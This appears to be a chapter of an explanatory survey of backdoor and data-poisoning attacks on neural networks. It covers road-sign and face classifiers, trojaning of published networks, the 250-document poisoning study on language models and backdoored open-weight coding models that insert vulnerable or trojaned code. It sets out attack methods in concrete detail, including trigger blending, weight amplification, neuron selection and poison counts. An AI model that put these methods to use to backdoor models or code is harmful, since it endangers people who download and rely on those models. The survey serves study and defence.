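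They then recorded the average output of every neuron in the last convolutional layer for clean signs and for stickered ones, and subtracted one set of averages from the other. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker made no difference to the rest, so this BadNet did contain something close to a separate trigger detector.

Liu and colleagues found the same separation in backdoored networks for faces and spoken digits, but not all backdoored networks have it. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports BadNets in which the backdoor neurons also respond to clean images. These networks were trained with other settings, such as a different learning rate or batch size.

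A user could not have drawn these maps, because the second one requires images with stickers. With only clean images, she could look for neurons that never activate, which the researchers propose as a possible defence. But an idle neuron is weak evidence of a backdoor, because Liu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored networks that stayed idle with and without the trigger.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

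The transfer experiment tests the second scenario. A user downloads a BadNet for American signs and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. She keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, enlarges the final layer and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Several popular tutorials recommended this approach.

The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a baseline network adapted in the same way from one without a backdoor. With the sticker, the new network's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the baseline's to 70.2%, so the backdoor accounts for most of the drop but not all of it. On Swedish warning signs, the sticker caused a large drop even without a backdoor. The baseline's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 50.8%, and the new network's fell from 63.5% to 40.9%.

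The neurons that had responded to the sticker on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones, because the user hadn't changed their layer. She had replaced the layers that turned this response into a label. The new layers were never trained on stickered signs, so the response acted as a kind of interference. That probably explains why the attack is so much weaker here. The attacker can no longer choose the label, and the network still classifies most stickered signs correctly.

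Gu and colleagues report an average drop in accuracy of 25% in the abstract. To get a drop that large, the attacker also multiplies the weights leading into the backdoor neurons by a factor k before publishing the American network, so that they respond more strongly to the sticker. The user then adapts the altered network as before.

| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Clean signs (%) | Stickered signs (%) | Difference (points) |
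|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| BadNet, k = 1 (unaltered) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| BadNet, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The figure of 25 is the gap in accuracy on stickered signs between the BadNet at k = 20 (45.1%) and the honest network (70.2%). Without amplification, the gap is 8.6 points. The researchers say amplification lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their own figures show a drop of 4.4 points compared with the honest network and 6.6 compared with the unamplified BadNet. Beyond k = 50, clean accuracy keeps falling and the gap hardly grows.

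The attacker performs the amplification by editing weights in a finished network by hand, which is model tampering in the strict sense and doesn't involve the training data. The most quoted number from the transfer experiment therefore depends on both data poisoning and model tampering, and an attacker who could only poison the data would get the smaller effect.

### The Caffe Model Zoo

The transfer attack works only if people download networks from strangers without much checking. To see whether they did, Gu and colleagues examined the Model Zoo of Caffe, a deep learning framework. The collection includes networks for recognising faces, flowers and makes of car. According to BAIR, the Berkeley group that maintains Caffe, community models go on a wiki page that anyone can edit, and contributors may host the weights file wherever they like, including on Dropbox.

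An entry typically links to a short page on GitHub with a description of the model, the address of the weights and a checksum. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the checksum and compare it with the published one. Caffe's download script does this automatically.

In 2017 the Zoo had 39 models, and 22 of the linked pages had no checksum. One popular entry, *Network in Network Imagenet Model*, a compact 29-megabyte image classifier hosted on Dropbox, had a checksum that didn't match the file. Its page had 49 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. People were clearly using the model, since one commenter asked about an error he got while fine-tuning it. An older checksum in the page's history didn't match either.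 The researchers suspect that the model's author updated the file and forgot to update the page.

When Gu and colleagues repeated the survey for the 2019 version, the mismatch was still there, and the page had 63 stars and 25 comments. Of 27 linked pages, 20 had no checksum. The automatic script failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users were presumably downloading by hand. Keras, another popular framework, did list checksums for its pre-trained models, but a bug kept it from checking them. When the researchers replaced one checksum with zeros, Keras still loaded the model, and they reported the bug.

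People may have compared the strings without mentioning it in the comments, and the researchers didn't find any backdoored model in either collection. The survey shows only that attackers had an opportunity. An attacker could break into the server that holds the weights, or replace the file on its way to the user if the connection is unencrypted. A checksum stored elsewhere would expose both attacks, if anybody checked it. The attacker could also add his own model to the wiki, or change a link to point to his page, and publish a correct checksum for the backdoored file, so that the strings match.

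Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories use digital signatures, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that the field has begun to adopt them. However, a signature shows who published a file, not whether the publisher is honest.

### Nothing for the victim to audit

Anyone who inspected the poisoned training sets could easily spot the poison. When Liu and colleagues repeated the road-sign attack, half the images showed a sign with a sticker and a plainly wrong label. The chance that 20 randomly chosen images would include none of these is about one in a million. Even with 10% poison, as in the weakest digit test, 50 random images would include at least one wrong label more than 99% of the time. The attack doesn't disguise the poison because the attacker doesn't expect anyone else to see it.

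The user who pays for training never receives the poisoned training set. If she audits her own images, she will find nothing wrong because they are clean. If she asks for the data the trainer used, he can send those same images back to her. She could retrain the network on them and get one she could trust, but she hired the trainer to avoid that expense.

The user who downloads a network has even less to examine. Her Swedish images are clean, but the backdoor is in layers that somebody else trained on American images. She could audit the public dataset named on the model's page, but she can't confirm that the attacker used no other data. Often the page names no dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, today's largest public collection, declare a training dataset in their metadata.

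## Poisoning by an outsider who adds only a few examples

The trainer in the BadNets experiments controlled the whole training set, so he could stamp a tenth of it or more. An outsider who only contributes images has a harder job. He doesn't choose the network or its settings, he never sees the rest of the training data, and his few examples must affect a network trained on hundreds of thousands of others.

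Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu, Bo Li, Kimberly Lu and Dawn Song studied this attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). In one of their examples, a building's doors open when a classifier recognises a person's face. Someone on the team that collects the training photographs adds a few of his own so that the system later mistakes him for a colleague who may enter more rooms. He may work for the company, but he is an outsider to the training process who knows nothing about the network and has no copy of the other images.

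### Five copies of one photograph

Chen and her co-authors used frames from YouTube videos, each labelled with the name of the person shown. After they dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, about 600,000 images of 1,283 people remained. They set aside some images for testing and others for the attacker, who never used any of the victim's training images. The victim's network, a nine-layer design called DeepID, recognised 97.83% of test faces when trained without poison. The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85.

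In the simplest attack, the attacker picks one photograph and makes five copies. In each copy he shifts every colour value by a random amount of up to 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to see. He labels all five with the colleague's name and adds them to the training set. In all ten runs of this attack, the network gave the colleague's name to the original photograph and to 20 copies with new noise, while its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

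Five examples among 600,000 were enough, but the network only had to memorise one photograph. The noise in the test copies was far smaller than the difference between two photographs of the same person taken a second apart. The attack also worked with any of 50 photographs that the researchers had taken themselves, but each photograph again served as its own key. These results don't show that someone could pass for a colleague in front of a camera. The attack is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor with a trigger.

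### Blended patterns and sunglasses

To get a trigger that works on any face, the attacker adds the same pattern to many different faces and gives them all the target label. One way to add it is to blend it in:

Π(k, x) = αk + (1 − α)x

Here x is the face, k is an image of the pattern and α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the pattern is. With α = 0.2, a face pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The attacker can use a low α in the training images, where somebody might notice the pattern, and a higher α later to trigger the backdoor reliably.

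Chen and colleagues tried two triggers, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. They blended the cartoon into 115 training images at a strength of only 2%. When they blended it into other faces at 20%, the network gave 83% of them the target label. The noise had to be stronger. After they blended it into 115 training images at 20%, it worked on 54% of other faces at 20% and on 97% at 50%. But at 20% the noise is still difficult to see, while the cartoon shows up like a watermark.

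Blending changes every pixel, so the attacker has to edit the picture after the camera has taken it. An accessory trigger avoids this. The attacker pastes a pair of glasses onto the faces in his training images, replacing only the pixels they cover, and later wears a real pair. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of about 90%.

The attacker can also combine the two methods, using glasses that are nearly transparent in the training images and fully visible at test time. With 57 images, the purple sunglasses still gave more than 90%, while a large pair of black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. The researchers suggest the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pair they tried exceeded 90%.

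For a physical test, five friends put on real sunglasses and reading glasses, and the researchers photographed each of them from five angles. To attack with one friend's photographs, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four and a varying number of digitally edited faces. With the sunglasses, 20 edited faces were enough for all five photographs of two of the friends to work. For the other three, at least one photograph still failed with 200 poisoned examples. The reading glasses were less effective, and with 80 poisoned examples the lowest success rate for any friend was one photograph in five.

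An outsider can therefore plant a trigger that works in front of a camera, though not for everyone and not from every angle. The 57 poisoned images make up less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the collection. But all 57 are labeled with one person's name, and the average person in the collection had only about 470 images. For a colleague with that many images, the attacker supplied about one in nine of the images the network used to learn the colleague's face. This share varies widely between targets, because some people had many more images than others.

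### Poison with correct labels

Each poisoned image in these attacks shows one person but is labeled with another's name, which a careful reviewer could notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this mismatch, and researchers have found two main ways to do it.

Shafahi and colleagues described the first, feature collision, in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). All layers of a network except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer divides the space of possible features into classes. Suppose the attacker wants the network to read one particular photograph of a stop sign, t, as a speed limit. He takes a picture of a speed-limit sign, b, and searches for a new picture x that makes this sum small:

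‖r(x) − r(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The function r gives a picture's features. The first term measures the distance in features between x and the stop sign t, the second measures the distance in pixels between x and the speed-limit sign, and β sets the balance between them. The result still looks like a speed-limit sign, so anybody would label it as one, but its features are close to those of the stop sign. When the owner trains the last layer, the boundary has to move to put x among the speed-limit signs, and t ends up on the same side.

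This attack uses no trigger and affects only the chosen photograph. The attacker needs to know more than the insider with the sunglasses did, because he can't compute r without the victim's network or a good substitute for it. If the owner retrains every layer, r changes, and x and t may move apart. The attack is best suited to use against a victim who downloads a well-known network and retrains only its last layer.

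The second way does use a trigger. An attacker who wants stickered signs to read as speed limits could add stickers to genuine pictures of speed-limit signs and leave every label correct. But the network can already recognise these signs by their numbers, so it doesn't have to learn anything about the sticker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe how Turner, Tsipras and Madry dealt with this in 2019 by weakening the natural features of the poisoned pictures. If the attacker distorts the number until the network can hardly use it, the sticker becomes the easiest feature to link to the label. The number must still be clear enough for a person to agree that the picture shows a speed-limit sign.

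### Stripes on German road signs

In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added a faint signal to a large share of the target class's training images, without otherwise changing the images or their labels.

For handwritten digits, the signal was a ramp that gradually brightens the image from left to right, by up to 30 on the 255-point scale. It is practically invisible against the dark background. When 30% of the 4s in the training set carried the ramp, the network classified 67% of other digits as 4 when they carried it too, and a ramp twice as strong raised this to 86%. When only 20% of the 4s carried it, these rates fell to 23% and 34%. Some digits were much easier targets. With 20% of the 2s corrupted, the attack worked 77% of the time.

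A ramp would get lost in a photograph of a street, so for road signs the researchers used stripes:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

This is the amount added to the pixel in row i and column j of a picture m columns wide. With f = 6 and Δ = 20, the brightness rises and falls by 20 six times across the picture. The researchers took the 16 most common classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with about 1,000 training images each, and added the stripes to 20% of the images in the target class, which is about 200 images, or a little over 1% of the training set.

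The experiments tested four target signs and several strengths of stripe at test time. The attack success rate ranged from 26% to 93%, and the best rate for each target was between 78% and 93%. These averages make the attack look more effective than it was, because they cover only the seven classes on which it worked best, out of the 15 it could have changed. In many cases the stripes also had to be considerably stronger at test time than in the training images. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% in every class, and adding stripes to more of the target class's training images hardly improved the attack.

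Barni and colleagues estimate that an attacker who keeps the labels correct needs about ten times as many poisoned examples. In this version, he also can't put the trigger on a sign with a sticker, because it is a pattern of stripes across the whole image. He would have to alter the picture somewhere between the camera and the classifier.

### Number or share?

Researchers have usually described the amount of poisoning as a share of the training set. Adding clean data protects a dataset only if an attack's success depends on that share. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, a larger dataset may even be easier to attack because it takes contributions from more places.

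The number of poisoned examples should matter for backdoors, because clean pictures don't carry the sticker and so don't contradict the rule that a sticker means "speed limit". Another million clean road signs would make the network better at reading signs but would do little to remove that rule. Damage to ordinary accuracy is different, because clean and poisoned examples affect the same predictions and the clean ones counteract the poisoned ones. This is why Kearns and Li's limit is a share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also found that the ordinary performance of the language models they trained got worse roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

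In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis studied this kind of poisoning in image-text models. These models learn from pictures paired with captions, mostly collected from the web, instead of from a fixed list of labels. Nobody checks that each caption fits its picture, so an attacker who publishes a picture can also write the caption that serves as its label, and has less need for clean-label methods. They reported that a very small share of poisoned pairs was enough to plant a backdoor.

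### 250 documents

The largest test of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data was done on language models. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), first from an enormous collection of text (pretraining) and then from smaller sets chosen to make it useful and safe. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 such models from scratch.

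The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers followed the usual practice of training on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model write gibberish after the phrase.

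The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 for every model size; with 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The result barely changed, even though the share was about 20 times smaller for the larger model.

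This test used only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the minimum needed could have risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without showing in the results. There is some evidence against such a rise. With 500 documents, the backdoor began to work in models of all sizes after they had read about the same number of poisoned documents.

In a further experiment, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the rule takes a certain number of separate updates. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when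 a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

Gibberish is easy to teach a model but of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, and they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

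### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has partly answered whether a backdoor survives further training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of their models, then trained the models on clean data to carry out commands on a computer. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, their largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

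The poisoned share behind these figures was 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount of text in the 250 documents. The attack still sometimes succeeded at the lowest share Hu and colleagues tried, about 500,000 tokens. They trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. But it does show that a harmful and fairly specific behaviour can persist through clean training, though it took much more poisoned text than making a model produce gibberish.

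A closer replication comes from an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples extracted about as much data when the fine-tuning set was four times as large. But a fourfold increase is a modest test, and the attack succeeded on only 6% to 8% of the examples.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a theoretical reason to think the poisoned share of the training data, π, still matters somewhat. In a simple linear classifier, the trigger strength needed scales as π^(−1/2), and in a model that can adapt its features to the trigger, it scales as π^(−1/4). An attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. In tests on digits, clothing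 and small colour photographs, networks that adapted their features needed a weaker trigger at every share.

The theory assumes unlimited training data, so it measures poisoned examples only as a share of the data, not as a number. Seddik and Seddik present it as consistent with the finding about 250 documents. Strictly, it predicts that the share matters a little, while Souly and her co-authors saw almost no effect when the share varied by a factor of 20. By the fourth-root rule, though, a share 20 times smaller would require a trigger only about twice as strong, and a phrase that is already easy to detect may be strong enough even at the smaller share.

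### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke and his co-authors found a case in which extra clean data makes a backdoor stronger. They trained a small network on ordinary handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

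Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised the figure to 60.5%, while adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. In the original mixture, every image of a 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to predict 7 from the digit's shape as easily as from the patch. With the clean images of 0 to 4 added, shape alone no longer predicted that label. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, so the clean images changed how widely the trigger applied.

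Most of the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* concern language models, and they follow the same pattern. To explain it, the researchers offer a formula for how much of the attacker's intended behaviour a model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/N + c/(a + qM))

N is the number of poisoned examples, M is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training tends to stay near the original model. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, values chosen for illustration, then L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L is 76%.

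As M grows, the last term approaches zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/N), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. With N = 100 the limit is about 6%, so the formula also allows for a minimum number of poisoned examples, as the failure with 100 documents suggests. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. Their own experiments departed from it at very low shares, where more clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The 250 documents must have been spread even more thinly across a pretraining run, yet they still worked, so neither set of results gives a rule that explains the other.

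An outsider who poisons an ordinary set of road-sign pictures does not need to add clean pictures for contrast, because the set already contains plenty of every sign.

The idea that clean data need not dilute a backdoor has reasonable support, but the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the trigger, the network and the behaviour. It would be a mistake to apply the figure of 250, which comes from text models, to image classifiers. A text model processes documents differently from the way a classifier matches pictures to 43 labels. The face-recognition experiments never varied the amount of clean data, and the digit experiment did so only with a very small network and images that are easy to learn.

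### How fragile the attacks are

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) made a sceptical case about poisoning attacks, based on how much their success depends on the test setting. Researchers had tested each attack in a setting of their own choosing, which made the success rates hard to compare and possibly too high. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran attacks under common conditions, many became much less effective when the setting changed.

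Chen and colleagues repeated their face-recognition attacks on VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had already trained on 2.6 million clean images, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. At a training strength of 5%, the Hello Kitty pattern had needed 230 poisoned images to exceed 90% on DeepID, but it needed 1,154 on VGG-Face. The number needed for the nearly transparent purple sunglasses rose from 57 to somewhere between 577 and 1,154. An attacker who can't see the network doesn't know which of these numbers applies, and if he guesses wrong, he may never learn why the attack failed.

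Even the choice of training algorithm can matter. In one language-model experiment, Clarke and his co-authors replaced the usual algorithm with a simpler one, and the backdoor disappeared completely.

One answer is that the attacker can add more examples than he expects to need. On VGG-Face, 1,154 images are still only about 0.2% of the collection. But much of the original claim is then lost, because all 1,154 images carry one name and would outnumber the existing images of an average person by more than two to one.

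A change of setting can also help the attacker. The random noise pattern needed 115 poisoned images to reach 97% on DeepID, but only 11 to reach 99.86% on VGG-Face. A defender who switches to a pre-trained network makes some triggers harder to plant and others easier, and doesn't know which kind the attacker has chosen. The attack by Hu and her co-authors is also some evidence that these attacks are not fragile in general, since it assumed no knowledge of the network or of any later stage of training.

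Fragility also makes it harder to rule out poisoning, because a test on the suspect data alone can miss it. Suppose an owner receives the 500 patched digits and the 2,000 ordinary ones from a supplier, trains a test network on them and tries the patch on a 5, a 6, an 8 and a 9. The patch has no effect nine times out of ten. But when she adds the batch to her own clean digits and trains a network on the combined set, the patch works on most digits.

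## Retraining a finished network to carry a trojan

An attacker can also add a backdoor to a network after an honest developer has trained and published it. He downloads the network, retrains it to respond to a trigger and puts his version online. He can see every weight, but he usually doesn't have the original training images, because developers often keep those private.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed how an attacker can work around this. (The first author is Yingqi Liu of Purdue University, not Kang Liu of the BadNets group.) In their example, a company publishes a network for driverless vehicles, and an attacker republishes it with one extra rule, to make a U-turn whenever a special sign appears by the road. The architecture is unchanged and only the weights differ.

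The lack of the original training images was an obstacle. In an early attempt, the researchers further trained a face-recognition network on public photographs of other people, all carrying the trigger. When the trigger was present, the network identified 99% of strangers as the target, but only 36% of the people it was originally trained to recognize. This kind of training changes the weights too little to override faces the network has learned.

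### A trigger, stand-in faces and a short retraining

The method that worked has three steps. The researchers' main example was VGG-Face, which recognises 2,622 people.

First, the attacker chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a square or the outline of a company logo, and an internal neuron to act as a switch. Some neurons hardly respond to anything he does inside the shape, so he looks for a well-connected one. For each neuron t in a middle layer, he adds up the sizes of the weights W(j, t) that reach it from the neurons j of the layer before, ignoring their signs, and takes the neuron with the largest total:

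maximise Σⱼ |W(j, t)|

He then adjusts the pixels inside the shape, a little at a time, to raise that neuron's output. The resulting coloured patch is the trigger. In one run, it raised the neuron's output from 0 to 107. A neuron picked at random stayed at 0, and the trojan built on it worked on 47.4% of known faces, compared with 91.6% for the trojan built on the well-connected neuron.

Second, he makes substitutes for the missing training images. For each name, he starts from an average face, computed from unrelated public photographs, and changes its pixels until the network assigns it that name with near certainty. The results mostly look nothing like the real people, but they contain the features that the network associates with each name, which is enough to preserve the network's original ability to recognize faces during retraining.

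Third, the attacker puts each substitute into a new training set twice, once plain with its own name and once with the trigger and the target's name. Gu and colleagues paired clean and stamped images in the same way. The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. In the paper's illustration, the neuron's output is 0.1 without the trigger and 10 with it, and retraining raises the weight from this neuron to the target label from 0.5 to 1. The neuron's contribution to the target's score therefore rises from 5 to 10 with the trigger, but only from 0.05 to 0.1 without it. Retraining also lowers other weights that lead to the target, so that the network doesn't become more likely to label ordinary faces as the target.

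### Why the attacker can't use any logo he likes

BadNets could use a Post-it note as its trigger because the attacker controlled the whole training run, so the network could learn to detect the note from the start. A finished network has no such detector. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly and none strongly. The attacker has to enlarge many weights to turn that weak signal into a wrong answer, which damages ordinary recognition. When they tried to strengthen the neurons that responded most to a given logo, accuracy on clean images fell from 78% to 65%, and the trigger worked only 64% of the time.

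Another shortcut is to skip the internal neuron and search for a patch that directly raises the target label's output. This kind of patch worked on 18.7% of known faces, while a patch aimed at an internal neuron worked on 100%, with the same clean accuracy. The researchers explain that a small region of the image may have little influence on any one label. Also, if the attacker targets the last layer, there are no later layers to retrain.

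The attacker therefore chooses the trigger's shape and position, but the network determines its colours. The attack falls between the two stop-sign sticker attacks described earlier. Like the graffiti stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the patch is found by searching a finished network. But the attacker then retrains the network to respond to it, so the attack is still a backdoor.

### Five applications

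Liu and colleagues attacked four classifiers and a network that steers a car. These are the results for the classifiers, in percent. "Other data" means inputs from outside the dataset that came with the network.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success, original data | Attack success, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 78.0 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Recognising speech | 99.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
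| Estimating age from a face | 55.8 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging the attitude of a sentence | 79.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The researchers report an average accuracy loss of 2.35 points, though the four losses in the table average just over 2.3. (Their text describes the "after" figures as the accuracy of the untouched networks, but their detailed results show that they belong to the trojaned ones.) The loss is similar to that of the worse BadNets, and a user who didn't know the original network's score would have no reason to notice it.

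The 100% result for other faces is less impressive than it looks, because these people aren't among the 2,622 the network was trained to recognize. Without the trigger, it assigns them an arbitrary name with low confidence, so the trigger can easily change the answer. The faces of people it was trained to recognize are a better test, and for them the result depended heavily on how visible the patch was. An opaque square covering 7% of the picture worked on 98.8% of these faces. At 30% transparency it worked on 86.8%, and at 70% transparency on 36.2%. The paper lists the trigger behind its 95.5% result as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

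The car drove in a simulator, where its network turned each view of the road into a steering angle between −1 and 1. The trigger was a picture on a roadside billboard. During retraining, the researchers taught the network to steer slightly to the right whenever the billboard was in view. The steering error stayed at 0.018 when the billboard was out of view but rose to 0.393 when it was visible, and the car eventually left the track. The network chooses a new angle for every frame, so small errors add up for as long as the billboard is visible. The network had learned to drive in the same simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how the trigger would work on a real road.

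The attack ran on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor. Attacking the car and the sentence classifier took less than two hours each, and attacking the speech and age networks took about seven. Liu and colleagues claim in the paper that even a very complex network takes less than a day, but their table lists 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, just for making the substitute faces. In their conference slides, they say "several days". Most of this time went into constructing a face for each of the 2,622 names, while retraining the face network took under four hours.

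In a variation, the attacker also retrains the network on the public dataset that users rely on to compare networks. The trojaned age network then scored 7.9 points higher than the original, and a trojaned version of VGG16, a popular image classifier, scored 2.7 points higher. The researchers note that these networks had overfitted to the dataset and weren't necessarily better on new pictures, but a user who picks the highest score would choose the trojaned copy. The trigger became less reliable in some cases, with its success rate falling to 67.2% on known faces.

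The trigger also still reduced accuracy after a user partly retrained the network. When the researchers replaced the last two layers of the age network to make it recognise gender, it classified 76.2% of ordinary faces correctly but only 56.0% of those with the trigger. A network without the trojan, adapted in the same way, scored 76.7% on ordinary faces and 74.8% on those with the trigger. With only two possible answers, 56% isn't much better than guessing, although the attacker can no longer choose the answer, as with the Swedish road signs.

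### Is this data poisoning?

The retraining set contains pictures with a trigger and a false label, and the network misbehaves because it learned from them. The set would count as poisoned data if judged only by its contents.

Liu and colleagues distinguish their attack from poisoning on the grounds that poisoning makes a model misbehave on normal inputs, while a trojaned model behaves normally until the trigger appears. That distinction doesn't hold up, because BadNets and the sunglasses attack of Chen and her colleagues both used poisoned data and barely changed accuracy on normal inputs.

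The two attacks are better distinguished by where the poisoned examples are. In the sunglasses attack, they are in the victim's training set, where the victim can look for them. Here the attacker makes them on his own laptop after the original training has finished, and can delete them once he has the new weights. An auditor who checked all 2.6 million photographs used to train VGG-Face would find no trace of the attack, because it didn't use those photographs. For the purposes of an audit, this is model tampering carried out with poisoned examples. Tang and colleagues later avoided the need for poisoned examples by attaching a module to the network instead.

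The same retraining can be part of a data poisoning attack if the attacker publishes his stamped pictures as a dataset and an honest developer fine-tunes her own network on them. The developer could then find the poison, because she has the pictures. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both routes for coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. A developer may download a poisoned dataset, or she may download a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), which gives her no data to audit.

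### Backdoors in open-weight language models

In 2018, producing the substitute faces was by far the slowest part of the work on VGG-Face. An attacker altering a language model that writes code can skip this step, because ordinary code is available everywhere. Many companies also now release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuning them is routine and inexpensive. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes how one developer made BadSeek, a coding model that inserts backdoors into some of the code it writes, in a weekend.

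Mada (2026), in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, reports a more systematic test. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair software faults and, when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to add a line that prints a harmless message. All five models added the line every time on 613 test prompts about the Linux kernel and never on 328 other prompts. They also repaired the original fault every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30.

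Perfect scores from five models suggest that the test was fairly easy. Most of the kernel prompts concerned files that weren't in the training data, but there were only four such files. The models also had the file's path, which is a strong clue. And Mada works for AISLE, a company that sells protection against this threat. Still, the result is easy to measure, since the line is either there or it isn't, and the unaltered models never produced it.

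The best-known demonstration came in July 2026 from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends (2026), which relied on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to ignore instructions about coding conventions. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

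The Digital Trends account is weak evidence for an exact number because it doesn't name the model, give a success rate or mention how many clean examples the training included. It also doesn't describe a trigger, so the model may have written unsafe code all the time, which would not be a backdoor in the sense used here.

The number ten also matters less for this attacker than the headlines suggested. Someone who runs the fine-tuning himself can use as many poisoned examples as he likes, and Mada used about 800. A small number matters to an outsider who has to slip examples into someone else's dataset, which is the situation Souly and colleagues studied. For an attacker with a published model, the hour and the $100 matter more.

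Some of these triggers appear during ordinary work, so nobody has to plant them the way someone must put a sticker on a stop sign. A programmer supplies Mada's trigger just by working on Linux. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses code formatting, which editing software often handles automatically, as its trigger. Its poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when the chosen style was present, and the poisoning had little effect on their normal performance.

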